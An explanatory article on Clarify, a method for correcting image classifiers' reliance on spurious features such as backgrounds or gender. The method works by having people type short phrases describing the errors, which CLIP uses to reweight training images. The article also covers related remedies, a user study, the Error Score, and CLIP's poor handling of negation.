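# Correcting an image classifier with written descriptions of its errors

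## The problem that written descriptions are meant to solve

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". Most are neural networks that learn from thousands or millions of example pictures, each already marked with its correct category, called the class label. A classifier can be right nearly all of the time and still repeatedly fail on one recognisable kind of picture. A person who looks through the failures can often name what they share in a word or two. Five researchers at Stanford University developed Clarify in 2023 and 2024 to make use of such descriptions. Someone types a short phrase, software finds the training images that match it, and the classifier is trained again with those images counting differently.

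### A shortcut through the background

The standard example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to make this sort of failure easy to study. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

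The background is therefore correlated with the class label but does not define it, since a mallard in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. Such a feature is called a spurious attribute. All images that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has the same structure, though nobody planned it. The task is to decide whether a person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. The group sizes below appear in *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on robustness across groups. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a related method, gives the same training counts for Waterbirds.

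| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
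| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all training images. The loss is a number that grows with how wrong a prediction is. Every image counts equally in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little more than 1% of the total weight. Classifying by the scenery alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, so a network can reduce its loss a lot early in training by relying on the scenery.

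In the CelebA training set, about 24% of women are blond, compared with 2% of men. A male face is therefore strong evidence for "not blond", while a female face is weak evidence either way. A classifier that relies on gender is most likely to misclassify blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues found that a network given standard training classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 240 exceptions (the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water). On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. It had apparently fitted the exceptions case by case, without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. When the researchers limited the network so that it could no longer fit every training image, standard training gave low accuracy on the rare group even in the training set, and the results on new images were worse still.

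Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups when each is measured separately, exposes this failure. Average accuracy hides it almost completely. Sagawa and colleagues compute the average for Waterbirds by weighting each group by its share of the training set, because the test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water. Under that weighting, if a classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 90% to 40%, its average accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points. Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. CelebA's test set contains 180 images of blond men, so each image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a point.

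### The same fault in newer models

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset and CelebA dates from 2015, so models trained on far larger and more varied data might no longer have the problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* on large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers searched these for errors that a spurious attribute could explain, such as concluding that a person walking with ski poles is skiing, which left 194 cases. For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored 30 or more points lower when the feature was present.

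They then tested 15 models on the pictures that contained the feature. All 15 scored 30 to 50 points lower on them than on ordinary questions from the same sources. The selection inflates that gap, since the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes and three of the tested models did the filtering. The other 12 models had no part in the filtering, though, and the gap was 35 points for OpenAI's o3 and 41 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the size of the gap in 2026 models is an open question.

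In the same work, fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on pictures with misleading features made it much better on kinds of misleading feature that were absent from its fine-tuning data, but lowered its overall performance by 14%. Ski poles usually do mean skiing, so a correction that suppresses such a cue also loses the cases in which the cue was right.

Ordinary image classifiers still have this problem too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, still use Waterbirds as a main benchmark. They trace how a background's influence spreads through a network's layers. Past some layer, replacing the internal values at the background's position no longer reverses its effect on the prediction.

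### Remedies that start from group labels

Before written descriptions, the usual remedies worked from group labels: a record, for individual images, of which group each belongs to. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) makes the fullest use of them. Where standard training minimises the average loss over all images, group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

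Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, g runs over the groups, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on image x_i with class label y_i. In practice, the training procedure keeps a running weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Each image changes the network in proportion to its group's weight, so a group of 56 images can affect the network more than a group of 3,498. Tracking the group weights added less than 5% to the running time in the tests of Sagawa and colleagues.

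Those researchers were the first to work out that the method can fail for large networks. A network big enough to fit every training image drives the loss of every group to almost zero, so minimizing the maximum in the formula has little further effect. On CelebA, with ordinary settings, group DRO did exactly as badly as standard training. It helped only when they kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by tens of points on both image datasets, while average accuracy fell by a few points.

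Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but not for images classified after training. That means 4,795 labels for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA. Both datasets already come with these labels, because the researchers who made Waterbirds pasted in the backgrounds themselves and CelebA includes gender among its facial attributes. A hospital or shop with its own pictures would have to pay someone to label them.

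The labels need not be perfect. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender from group DRO and supplied "wearing lipstick" instead, together with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. This rough substitute recovered most of the benefit, with worst-group accuracy across the original four groups about 8 points lower than with gender labels and about 41 points higher than with standard training.

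A less demanding remedy came from examining what the network had learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the standard way and tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was within two points of that of a network trained only on birds against grey. This held even when every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land. So the network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer, which combines the features computed by the rest of the network into a score for each class, gave the background too much weight.

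Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, follows from that finding. The first step is standard training on all the data, which requires only class labels. The second step replaces the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set that has the same number of images from every group, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In such a set the background doesn't help predict the kind of bird, so training doesn't push the new layer to rely on it. Because only one layer changes, the second step is logistic regression, a simple statistical fit that takes minutes on a single graphics processor even for more than a million images. Kirichenko and colleagues found DFR competitive with group DRO on the usual benchmarks.

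DFR needs group labels only for the balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues built this set from the validation images, keeping all of the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. For Waterbirds, each draw has 133 images from each of four groups, or 532 in total, and they averaged the results of ten draws. Building a small balanced set can still require many labels when one group is very rare. A balanced draw from CelebA's validation set has only 728 images, but to find the 182 blond men, an annotator without gender labels would have to go through 3,056 pictures of blond people.

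A more basic difficulty with both group DRO and DFR is that someone has to know what the spurious attribute is before anyone can label it. The researchers who made Waterbirds chose the attribute themselves, but a new dataset has too many candidates (background, lighting, camera angle, the hand holding the object) to label them all in advance. Some methods try to get around this by treating the images that a first network gets wrong as a guess at the rare group. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all of these methods still use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings.

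### From labels to a phrase

Clarify relies on a model called CLIP to measure how well a phrase fits an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, so that both are positions in one shared space. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and moved every image closer to its own text and further from the other 32,767. After training, the word "forest" lies near photographs of forests, including photographs that no one labelled. The closeness of a phrase and an image is a single number, their similarity, which software can compute for every image in a training set without further human work.

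*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) is built on the view that people are good at giving feedback about concepts and that existing ways of teaching a classifier waste this skill. A person who looks at misclassified waterbirds and types "forest" has made one statement about the whole dataset. The system then uses CLIP similarity to apply that statement to the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set. An annotator recording backgrounds would have to judge each of those images separately, or 4,795 images to cover both classes. The resulting split by background is only approximate, but the lipstick experiment gives some reason to think that an approximate split can be good enough.

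The timing of feedback matters as much as its form. Group labels describe the images and do not depend on the classifier's predictions. In Clarify, a person writes feedback only after a first round of standard training, while looking at the classifier's mistakes, so they do not have to guess in advance what might go wrong. Lee and colleagues call this feedback negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what the classifier should disregard. They argue that people find it easier to spot an error than to state a rule for recognising a waterbird.

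With a written description, Clarify still needs class labels for the training images and for a separate set used to reveal the classifier's mistakes. It also relies heavily on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Clarify cannot correct failures that are hard to describe briefly, and that CLIP's coverage of specialised material such as medical images is limited. A hidden spurious attribute could do real harm in such fields, and the older remedies remain useful there.

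The system first appeared in December 2023 at workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, under the title *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*. The abstract described using a phrase either to reweight the existing training images or to guide the collection of new ones. A full paper under the present name followed on the preprint server arXiv in February 2024, and Lee and colleagues published it that October at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, in Pittsburgh. The experiments in the full paper use only reweighting.

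## Getting a useful phrase from an annotator

Clarify is a web page that an annotator uses after a classifier has had standard training. The classifier has already made predictions on labelled validation images that were not used in training, and the annotator describes its mistakes in words. Lee and colleagues explain the page with a toy example, in which a classifier should sort small drawings into squares and ovals but sorts them by colour instead of shape.

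### One round on the screen

The page shows images from one class at a time, such as squares. The squares that the classifier got right are on the left, and the ones it mistook for ovals are on the right. The annotator only has to look for a difference between the two sides, not decide what any image is. In this example, the squares on the left are blue and those on the right are red.

The annotator then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." Lee and colleagues chose this wording because people outside machine learning may not know what a model failure or a feature is. In the example, the annotator types "red".

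The software uses CLIP to compute the similarity between the phrase and every validation image in the class, and counts any image above a similarity threshold as matching. The page then sorts the images again, with the matching ones on the right and the others on the left. It also shows the Error Score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates the misclassified images from the correctly classified ones. The annotator can set the threshold after looking at a sample of images or let the software pick the value that gives the highest score. A table keeps the earlier phrases and their scores so the annotator can compare attempts and try again.

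The classifier is retrained only after the annotator has finished. Until then, the score measures how well a phrase accounts for the mistakes the classifier has already made. Each attempt therefore takes little compute, but the annotator never sees whether a phrase improved the classifier.

### Why the question is about failures

Earlier systems asked people which features a classifier should use. Lee and colleagues ask about its mistakes instead, partly because people spot an error more easily than they state a rule, and partly because there may be less to describe. A definition has to be complete to be useful, but a classifier that is usually right may have only a few recurring faults, which an annotator can name one by one.

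The question makes sense only if the mistakes have something in common, but a person who has to fill in the blank will usually write something whether or not a pattern exists. The sentence is also worded for something present in the image. "Trees" fits it well, but errors fit less easily when they involve something missing or a relation, such as a bird that is small compared with the rest of the scene.

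### Two ways for a phrase to fail

If an annotator types "red" and gets a low Error Score, colour may have nothing to do with the mistakes. Or colour may be the right explanation, but CLIP has matched the word to the wrong images, so the software tests a different split from the one the annotator had in mind.

The second sorting on the page lets the annotator tell these apart. If red squares are scattered over both sides, the wording is the problem, and the annotator can keep the idea and try "red square" or "crimson". If the red squares are all on the right and the score is still low, CLIP is matching the phrase correctly and the idea is wrong. The annotator should then return to the original view and look for another feature, such as the squares' size or orientation.

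It makes sense to look at the images before the score, because a low score can come from a wrong explanation or from a poor wording of a correct one. An annotator who goes by the score alone may drop a correct explanation after one poor wording. A phrase may also score well although the images on the right don't show what it describes, because CLIP has picked up something else that goes with the mistakes. The software can still use such a phrase for retraining, but the annotator would be wrong to take it as an explanation of the mistakes.

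### What 26 people typed

Lee and colleagues tested the page with 26 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a brief tutorial, each participant worked on the class with the highest error rate in each of Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA that was the class of blond people, where the known weak group is blond men. In Waterbirds it appears to have been the class of waterbirds, judging by the phrases, and the weak group there is waterbirds on land.

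Lee and colleagues published every phrase that the participants typed. The phrases fall into several kinds.

| Kind of phrase | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The spurious attribute, as seen in the errors | "forest", "trees", "greenery" | "men", "males" |
| The spurious attribute, as seen in the correct images | "water", "ocean coasts" | "women", "females" |
| Another subset of the class | "seagulls", "artic birds" | "bleach blonds", "darker blond hair" |
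| The class, or a part that all its members have | "birds", "wings", "beak" | "hair", "golden hair" |
| A vague remark about the pictures | "been generated by ai" | "bad lighting", "hazy" |
| Several conditions chained together | "very dark backgrounds and a lot of trees" | "short or curly hair" |
| A negation | "no water" | "not blond" |
| A colour with no obvious referent | "red" | "red", "pink" |

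"Forest" works because it describes something that CLIP can detect and that most of the misclassified waterbirds share. It is also specific to the errors, since nearly all the correctly classified waterbirds are on water. "Forest" or "forests" was the most effective phrase for at least six of the 26 participants, and many others chose related words such as "trees", "leaves" or "plants". The exact word matters little as long as it identifies land backgrounds.

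Some people named what they saw on the left of the screen, although the sentence asked about errors. "Water" was the highest-scoring phrase for three participants, but it describes images the classifier does well on, waterbirds with water behind them. The phrase can still be useful because it separates waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land, and the retraining step treats the two sets alike.

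Several participants wrote about shades of blond instead of gender. Lee and colleagues report that the classifiers consistently misclassified people with "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, a weakness nobody had previously identified. Unlike gender, shade helps determine whether someone is blond, and the people who labelled CelebA may not have agreed on whether very dark shades counted. Some of these errors may therefore come from doubtful labels. Retraining can make a classifier rely less on gender, but it can't resolve disagreement about which shades are blond.

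An annotator may name the class, such as "birds", which doesn't help explain the errors because every image on the page contains a bird. "Wings" and "beak" have the same problem. Lee and colleagues list this among the main problems with the answers they got, and the design of the page may contribute to it. Someone who looks only at the right-hand side for what the pictures have in common will correctly answer "birds", and will see the problem only if they look at the left-hand side as well. "Seagulls" is better because it describes only some waterbirds, but it helps only if the classifier does worse on gulls or if gulls tend to appear on one kind of background.

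**Vague remarks.** One participant wrote that the Waterbirds pictures had "been generated by ai", and another that the birds didn't look real. Both had noticed something real, but the researchers who made Waterbirds pasted every bird onto its background, so the remarks apply equally to both sides of the screen. "Bad lighting" in CelebA might describe a real fault, but such a short phrase gives CLIP little information.

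Several participants kept adding conditions to a phrase until its Error Score rose. One participant's best phrase, both by Error Score and by the accuracy of the retrained classifier, was "dark backgrounds and tall trees." A longer phrase can describe a scene more exactly, but one of its parts may also bring in extra images. For example, "men or short hair" includes women with short hair, whom the classifier may label correctly.

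CLIP handles negated phrases badly. "No water" accurately describes a waterbird in a forest, but CLIP treats a text much like an unordered bag of words, so the phrase probably ends up close to pictures of water. The resulting split would then be the reverse of the one the annotator meant, but as with "water", that need not ruin it. For one participant, "no water" gave the best retrained classifier of all their phrases. "Not blond" does worse on a page that contains only blond people, because nothing on the page fits it.

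The answer "red" appears in both datasets. In CelebA it may refer to hair, as other participants wrote "red hair" and "redheads". It has no such explanation in Waterbirds, but another participant mentioned "a red outline", and someone commented after the study that they had looked for a pattern among the "red (incorrect) squares". It seems likely that the page marked wrong predictions in red and that a few people described the marking. Another possibility is that the tutorial used the toy example, in which the misclassified images are red squares, and a participant carried the word over from it. In either case, CLIP compares the word with the photographs, which have no red outlines.

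The published list can also be used to test the Error Score, because it shows which of each participant's phrases scored highest and which led to the best worst-group accuracy after retraining. In CelebA, "men" or "males" was the top-scoring phrase for at least nine participants, but only four participants got their best retrained classifier from a phrase that mentioned men. So for at least five participants, a lower-scoring phrase gave a better result than the one that named the known attribute. The list doesn't include the margins, which may be small, and Lee and colleagues call the score a rough proxy meant to guide non-experts. But when an annotator enters several phrases for a class, Clarify retrains with the highest-scoring one, so some of the better phrases go unused.

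### How the participants found it

Participants commented mostly on strategy. Several said they looked for features that the misclassified images shared. One said they looked for what was different about the incorrect images, entered a first guess and worked from there, which is closer to what the page requires. Some found the study confusing at first, and one found it harder than expected to think of new phrases. Another said the aim was clear but the weakness was hard to find, and one other participant had fun trying things out.

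Two of the comments point to faults in the page. One participant kept losing track of how they had worded their latest guess and wanted the table to highlight it. Another didn't know how detailed a phrase could be or how many conditions it could contain. This person tried to keep phrases short and did well with "men", but sometimes had to combine conditions to score well, and the page had no guidance on whether that was allowed.

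Lee and colleagues report that the answers were uneven. Some were too generic to use, such as "the model is wrong", and they consider conveying the right level of detail an open problem for this kind of page. Some users noticed only very prominent things, such as a large object in the picture. Lee and colleagues suspect that some users struggled because they had no idea what the classifier could and couldn't do. A forest behind a bird and the gender of a face are about as easy to see and name as a spurious attribute can be, so the study didn't test Clarify's known limits with specialised or hard-to-describe faults.

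### How often people describe errors correctly

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one strong pattern that researchers already knew about. *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a 2023 study by a separate group (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues), is a better guide to ordinary use because it tested whether people could describe the weaknesses of a classifier that nobody had deliberately given a flaw. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they collected sets of images in which the network often missed the object. Fifteen computer science students, all with some background in machine learning, each looked at 12 sets and described the group of images on which they thought the network did badly.

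The sets came from three sources. Two were algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, designed to find groups of similar images with many errors. Domino judges similarity with CLIP, and PlaneSpot uses the network's own internal values. The third source was a random draw from the misclassified images, which represented the usual practice of scrolling through the errors. The students did not know which source a set came from.

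Johnson and colleagues then tested each description on other images, a step they say earlier studies mostly skipped. They ranked the images of the class by CLIP similarity to the description, checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on typical images of the class. Of the 180 descriptions, 44 had fewer than 15 matching images, too few to test. Of the other 136, 70 (51%) were correct.

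| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Both algorithms' sets had significantly more fitting images than the random draw, but only Domino's led to a significantly higher share of correct descriptions. The check is approximate because it relies on CLIP to retrieve the test images, and for four of the five objects, the network did better on the images that CLIP rated most typical. The order of the three sources stayed the same when the researchers changed the 20-point cut-off.

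In the result most relevant to Clarify, Johnson and colleagues found that descriptions fitting most images in a set were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. A description can therefore fit nearly every error on the screen and still be wrong about the network. Some earlier researchers had assumed that such a description must be right. Of the descriptions of the sets from the two algorithms, 61% were correct overall, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images.

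Their explanation is that the algorithms look for errors and so may return a lopsided sample of a group. For example, the network might miss 20 giraffes standing among trees but find several hundred others in the same setting. A person who sees only the 20 misses will conclude that trees cause the errors, because the screen doesn't show the successes.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each set, and for the two algorithms, all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the sets, each of the three described something different.

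Clarify guards against part of this problem by showing correct predictions next to the errors and lowering the Error Score if a phrase matches both. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study had no such check, and some asked for one. One student wanted to retrieve other images while writing, to see how good the description was. The study didn't test such a check, so it doesn't show how much one would help. It does suggest that an unsorted collection of errors, which Clarify's annotators start with, is the hardest material to describe correctly.

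Clarify scores a phrase on the same validation images the annotator used to come up with it. An annotator who tries a dozen phrases and keeps the best may therefore keep one that scored well by luck, especially in a class with few errors. Anyone with enough labelled images could hide some from the annotator and score the final phrase on those.

### Choosing annotators, images and wording

Lee and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific with more than 50 submissions and an approval rate of at least 95%. Participants lived in the United States, had English as their primary language and had some programming experience. They didn't need to know about machine learning, and some of them found phrases with Error Scores at least as high as those of the researchers' own phrases. For images of common things, it therefore seems more useful to ask several ordinary annotators than to look for one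 skilled one. Johnson and colleagues' students often disagreed, so a single annotator's phrase is partly a matter of chance, and the software can score five people's phrases as easily as one person's. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could also discuss its differing descriptions, since different people bring different knowledge to the same pictures.

For medical scans, factory parts and satellite images, the annotator has to know what is worth noticing, and neither study included people with that knowledge. Johnson and colleagues expect that clinicians, for example, would interpret a set of errors differently from students. Expertise alone is not enough for Clarify, because CLIP must also have learned the terms that the expert uses.

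**How many images to show.** Johnson and colleagues limited each set to 20 images because they worried that more would overload people and lengthen the task. Several participants wanted more. The mix of images probably matters more than the number. Showing twenty errors alone encourages the giraffe mistake, while showing ten errors next to ten correct predictions lets the annotator compare the two. Johnson and colleagues also propose showing counter-evidence, meaning images that fit the description but that the classifier got right. Clarify already has the information to do this. After each attempt, it could put these images at the top of the page, so an annotator who had typed "birds" would see that the classifier gets plenty of birds right.

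Simple changes to the instructions might prevent most of the weak answers in the Clarify study. To avoid answers like "birds", the page could ask for something that is common in the images on the right and rare in those on the left, and reject the name of the class. A sentence on length would have helped the participant who didn't know whether to combine conditions. Using a tutorial example that doesn't depend on colour, and marking errors with a symbol instead of a colour, would remove the most likely sources of the answer "red". None of these changes has been tested yet.

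Annotators also need a way to say that they see no pattern. Johnson and colleagues warned their students that some sets might be incoherent but still asked for a description of each one. Clarify's sentence doesn't allow that answer either. If an annotator has to write something, the software will split the class by that description, even if the errors have nothing in common.

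## Turning the phrase into two sets of images

Before retraining, the software must identify which training images the phrase fits. Clarify does this with a similarity formula and a cut-off chosen on the validation images.

### Similarity and threshold

Let e_I be the list of numbers that CLIP produces for an image I, and e_T the list for a phrase T. Lee and colleagues measure how well the two fit by the cosine of the angle between them:

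$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T)=\frac{e_I\cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I\rVert\,\lVert e_T\rVert}$$

The upper part multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The lower part divides by the lengths of the lists, so that only their directions matter. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their similarity is 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. CLIP's lists have hundreds of numbers. Clarify always computes the similarity with a large version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, even when the classifier uses a smaller one.

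Every waterbird picture has some similarity to "forest", including a gull over open sea, so the formula alone doesn't divide anything. That takes a similarity threshold, written τ. The complete annotation is therefore a triple (c, T, τ) of class, phrase and threshold, such as waterbird, "forest" and 0.2 (an invented value). The software applies it to the training images x_i whose class label y_i is c:

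$$D_{>}=\{x_i : y_i=c,\ \mathrm{sim}(x_i,T)>\tau\}\qquad D_{\le}=\{x_i : y_i=c,\ \mathrm{sim}(x_i,T)\le\tau\}$$

Each of these two sets is a slice, meaning a part of one class that approximates a true group. In Waterbirds, this triple divides the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set but not the 3,682 landbirds.

The software uses the classifier's mistakes only on the validation images, where they help to choose the phrase and the threshold. It sorts the training images only by their similarity to the phrase, so a waterbird in a forest goes into the matching slice even if the classifier got it right. This is necessary because a large network may classify every training image correctly, as the one trained by Sagawa and colleagues did, leaving no training errors to use.

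A threshold chosen on the validation images can be much less precise on the training images if the two sets have different mixes of backgrounds. In Waterbirds, half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, compared with 5% in the training set. Suppose a phrase matches 80% of the waterbirds on land and 10% of those on water. It then picks out about 106 validation images on land and 13 on water, but about 45 training images on land and 106 on water. Although just 30% of the training slice shows land, it is still useful for retraining because only about 1% of the remaining waterbirds are on land.

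### The Error Score

Unless the annotator sets the threshold, it depends on the Error Score. To compute the score, the software treats the phrase as a crude predictor of mistakes: images on one side of the threshold should be the ones the classifier got wrong. It works out the share of wrong images that the phrase places correctly and the share of correct images that it places correctly, and averages the two. This is class-balanced accuracy, written Acc_τ. The score is

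$$\text{Error Score}=2\times\left(\max_{\tau}\mathrm{Acc}_{\tau}-0.5\right)$$

An uninformative phrase has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and scores 0, and a phrase that separates the mistakes perfectly scores 1.

Take an invented class of 50 validation images, 40 classified correctly and 10 wrongly.

| Phrase | Wrong images matched | Correct images matched | Balanced accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
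| "forest" | 8 of 10 | 4 of 40 | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 | 0.70 |
| "forest", lower threshold | 9 of 10 | 12 of 40 | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "dark" | 6 of 10 | 20 of 40 | (0.60 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.55 | 0.10 |
| A phrase that matches nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 40 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50 | 0 |

The calculation simplifies to the share of wrong images matched minus the share of correct images matched, which for "forest" is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The lower threshold matches one more wrong image but also eight more correct ones, so the software keeps the higher threshold.

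Balancing matters because mistakes are usually the minority. By plain accuracy, a phrase that matches nothing would be right on 40 of the 50 images, or 80%, and would beat "dark", which is right on 26. But balancing also lets a few images change the score a lot. In this example, each extra mistake that a phrase matches adds 0.10, while each extra correct image subtracts only 0.025. A difference of 0.10 between two phrases may therefore be due to a single image.

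A phrase with a high score predicts mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily name a spurious attribute. "Blurry" might score well because blur hides the bird's beak and feet, which a good classifier should use. A spurious attribute can also score close to 0 if the classifier ignores it, and then there is nothing to correct. The annotator has to judge whether the attribute should matter.

Lee and colleagues stress that the score is not part of the training loss. It still influences the result indirectly, through the choice of threshold and phrase.

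### Why "water" and "forest" can give the same split

In the example, "forest" matches 8 wrong and 4 correct images, leaving 2 wrong and 36 correct images unmatched. An exactly opposite phrase, which "water" might be, would match those 38 images instead, so the two sets would only swap places. Retraining treats the two sets alike, and two participants in the user study got their best retrained classifier by typing "water".

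Real phrases are not perfect opposites. A photograph of a lake with trees along the far shore may match both words, and one of a bamboo thicket may match neither very well. The two splits therefore agree on the clear cases and differ on the borderline ones.

Lee and colleagues' definition of the score doesn't settle whether mistakes below the threshold count as well as those above it. If only mistakes above it count, "water" would get 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70 in the example. The software would then get a higher score from an extreme threshold that put every image on one side, which is useless as a split, so an annotator who types "water" would need to set the threshold by hand. Some participants did get their highest score with "water", which suggests that both directions count, although their other phrases may simply have been weak.

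### Negation

All of this assumes that CLIP matches a phrase to the images a person would choose. The best-measured exception is negation.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of about 79,000 test examples. In one task, the model is given an image and four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny, and has to pick the true one. On photographs from VOC2007, a standard collection of everyday objects, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true description was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was a denial. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP does worse than chance because it matches a denial to images that show the object the denial names.

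Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) later tested the same model in *Negation Through Affirmation* and got almost the same figures on VOC2007 and similar ones on COCO photographs. The table shows CLIP's accuracy by the form of the true description.

| Form of the true description | VOC2007 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| "This image includes A" | 82.6% | 69.1% |
| "This image includes A but not B" | 59.0% | 39.3% |
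| "This image does not include B" | 3.3% | 6.8% |

These tests compare several texts with one image, while Clarify compares many images with one text. Image search is a closer parallel. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a sentence such as "There is no x in the image" to COCO captions, the share of searches that returned the right picture in the first five results fell by only 6.8 points. But the rest of the caption still described the picture, so CLIP could find it even if it ignored the negation.

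Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out another fault in this kind of scoring, which accepts only one picture as correct even if others fit the query. They instead had a separate vision-language model check whether each result matched the scene and left out the excluded object. On 900 short queries, such as a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, CLIP's first result from a pool of 25,000 images passed both checks 44.9% of the time.

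A phrase that only denies something, such as "no water", gives CLIP nothing else to match. In an example from Pokhrel and colleagues, a search meant to exclude giraffes returned giraffes in all of its first four results. They chose the example, but it is consistent with the low figures in the last row of the table.

A larger CLIP doesn't handle negation much better. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement between versions with 86 million and 632 million parameters. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) also reports poor results for ViT-L/14, the size that Clarify uses for matching, whether or not the negated object is in the picture. *Not Just What's There* (2026) shows that CLIP gives a sentence and its negation similar embeddings.

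Sammani and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data. Captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture, and a training batch almost never contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so matching the nouns was enough to do well. The text part of CLIP does encode the word "not". Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its intermediate values, and it could tell captions from their denials at least 99% of the time. Pushing those values in the direction of denial raised the success rate on the short queries from 44.9% to 54.3%, which still leaves almost half of the searches wrong.

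An annotator who types "no water" will see at once that the split is reversed, because the right-hand side of the page will show birds on water. Pokhrel and colleagues also use a reversal for descriptions that only deny something. To score "no chair", their software measures the evidence for a chair and flips it around a fixed reference value. Clarify can reverse a split with almost no extra work because it keeps both sides of the threshold.

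Phrases that mix a negation with a positive description are more harmful. One participant in the Clarify study typed "no water and dark backgrounds". CLIP is likely to give higher scores to pictures with water and pictures with dark backgrounds, so the right-hand side would hold some of each and neither side would correspond to a group. The simplest fix is to remove the negation and describe what the pictures do contain.

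Replacing CLIP with a model that answers questions about pictures would not necessarily solve the problem. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such models on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that accuracy dropped substantially when a question contained a negation. The checking model that Sammani and colleagues used avoids this difficulty because its question contains no negation. It is asked whether the object is there, and the right answer is no.

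### Several conditions and ambiguous words

Negation is one case of a wider weakness. Sammani and colleagues argue that because CLIP represents a whole text or image as a single list of numbers, it is unreliable at matching properties to the right objects and at handling positions. A phrase such as "small bird, tall trees" may match a large bird among saplings, because both contain the same four ideas.

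In their results on long NegBench captions, CLIP's first result from a pool of 5,000 photographs fitted the rest of the description only 47% of the time, even ignoring the excluded object. This search is harder than Clarify's task, where the images already belong to one class and the phrase only has to sort them into two sets. None of these studies tested CLIP on phrases joined by "or", such as "men or short hair".

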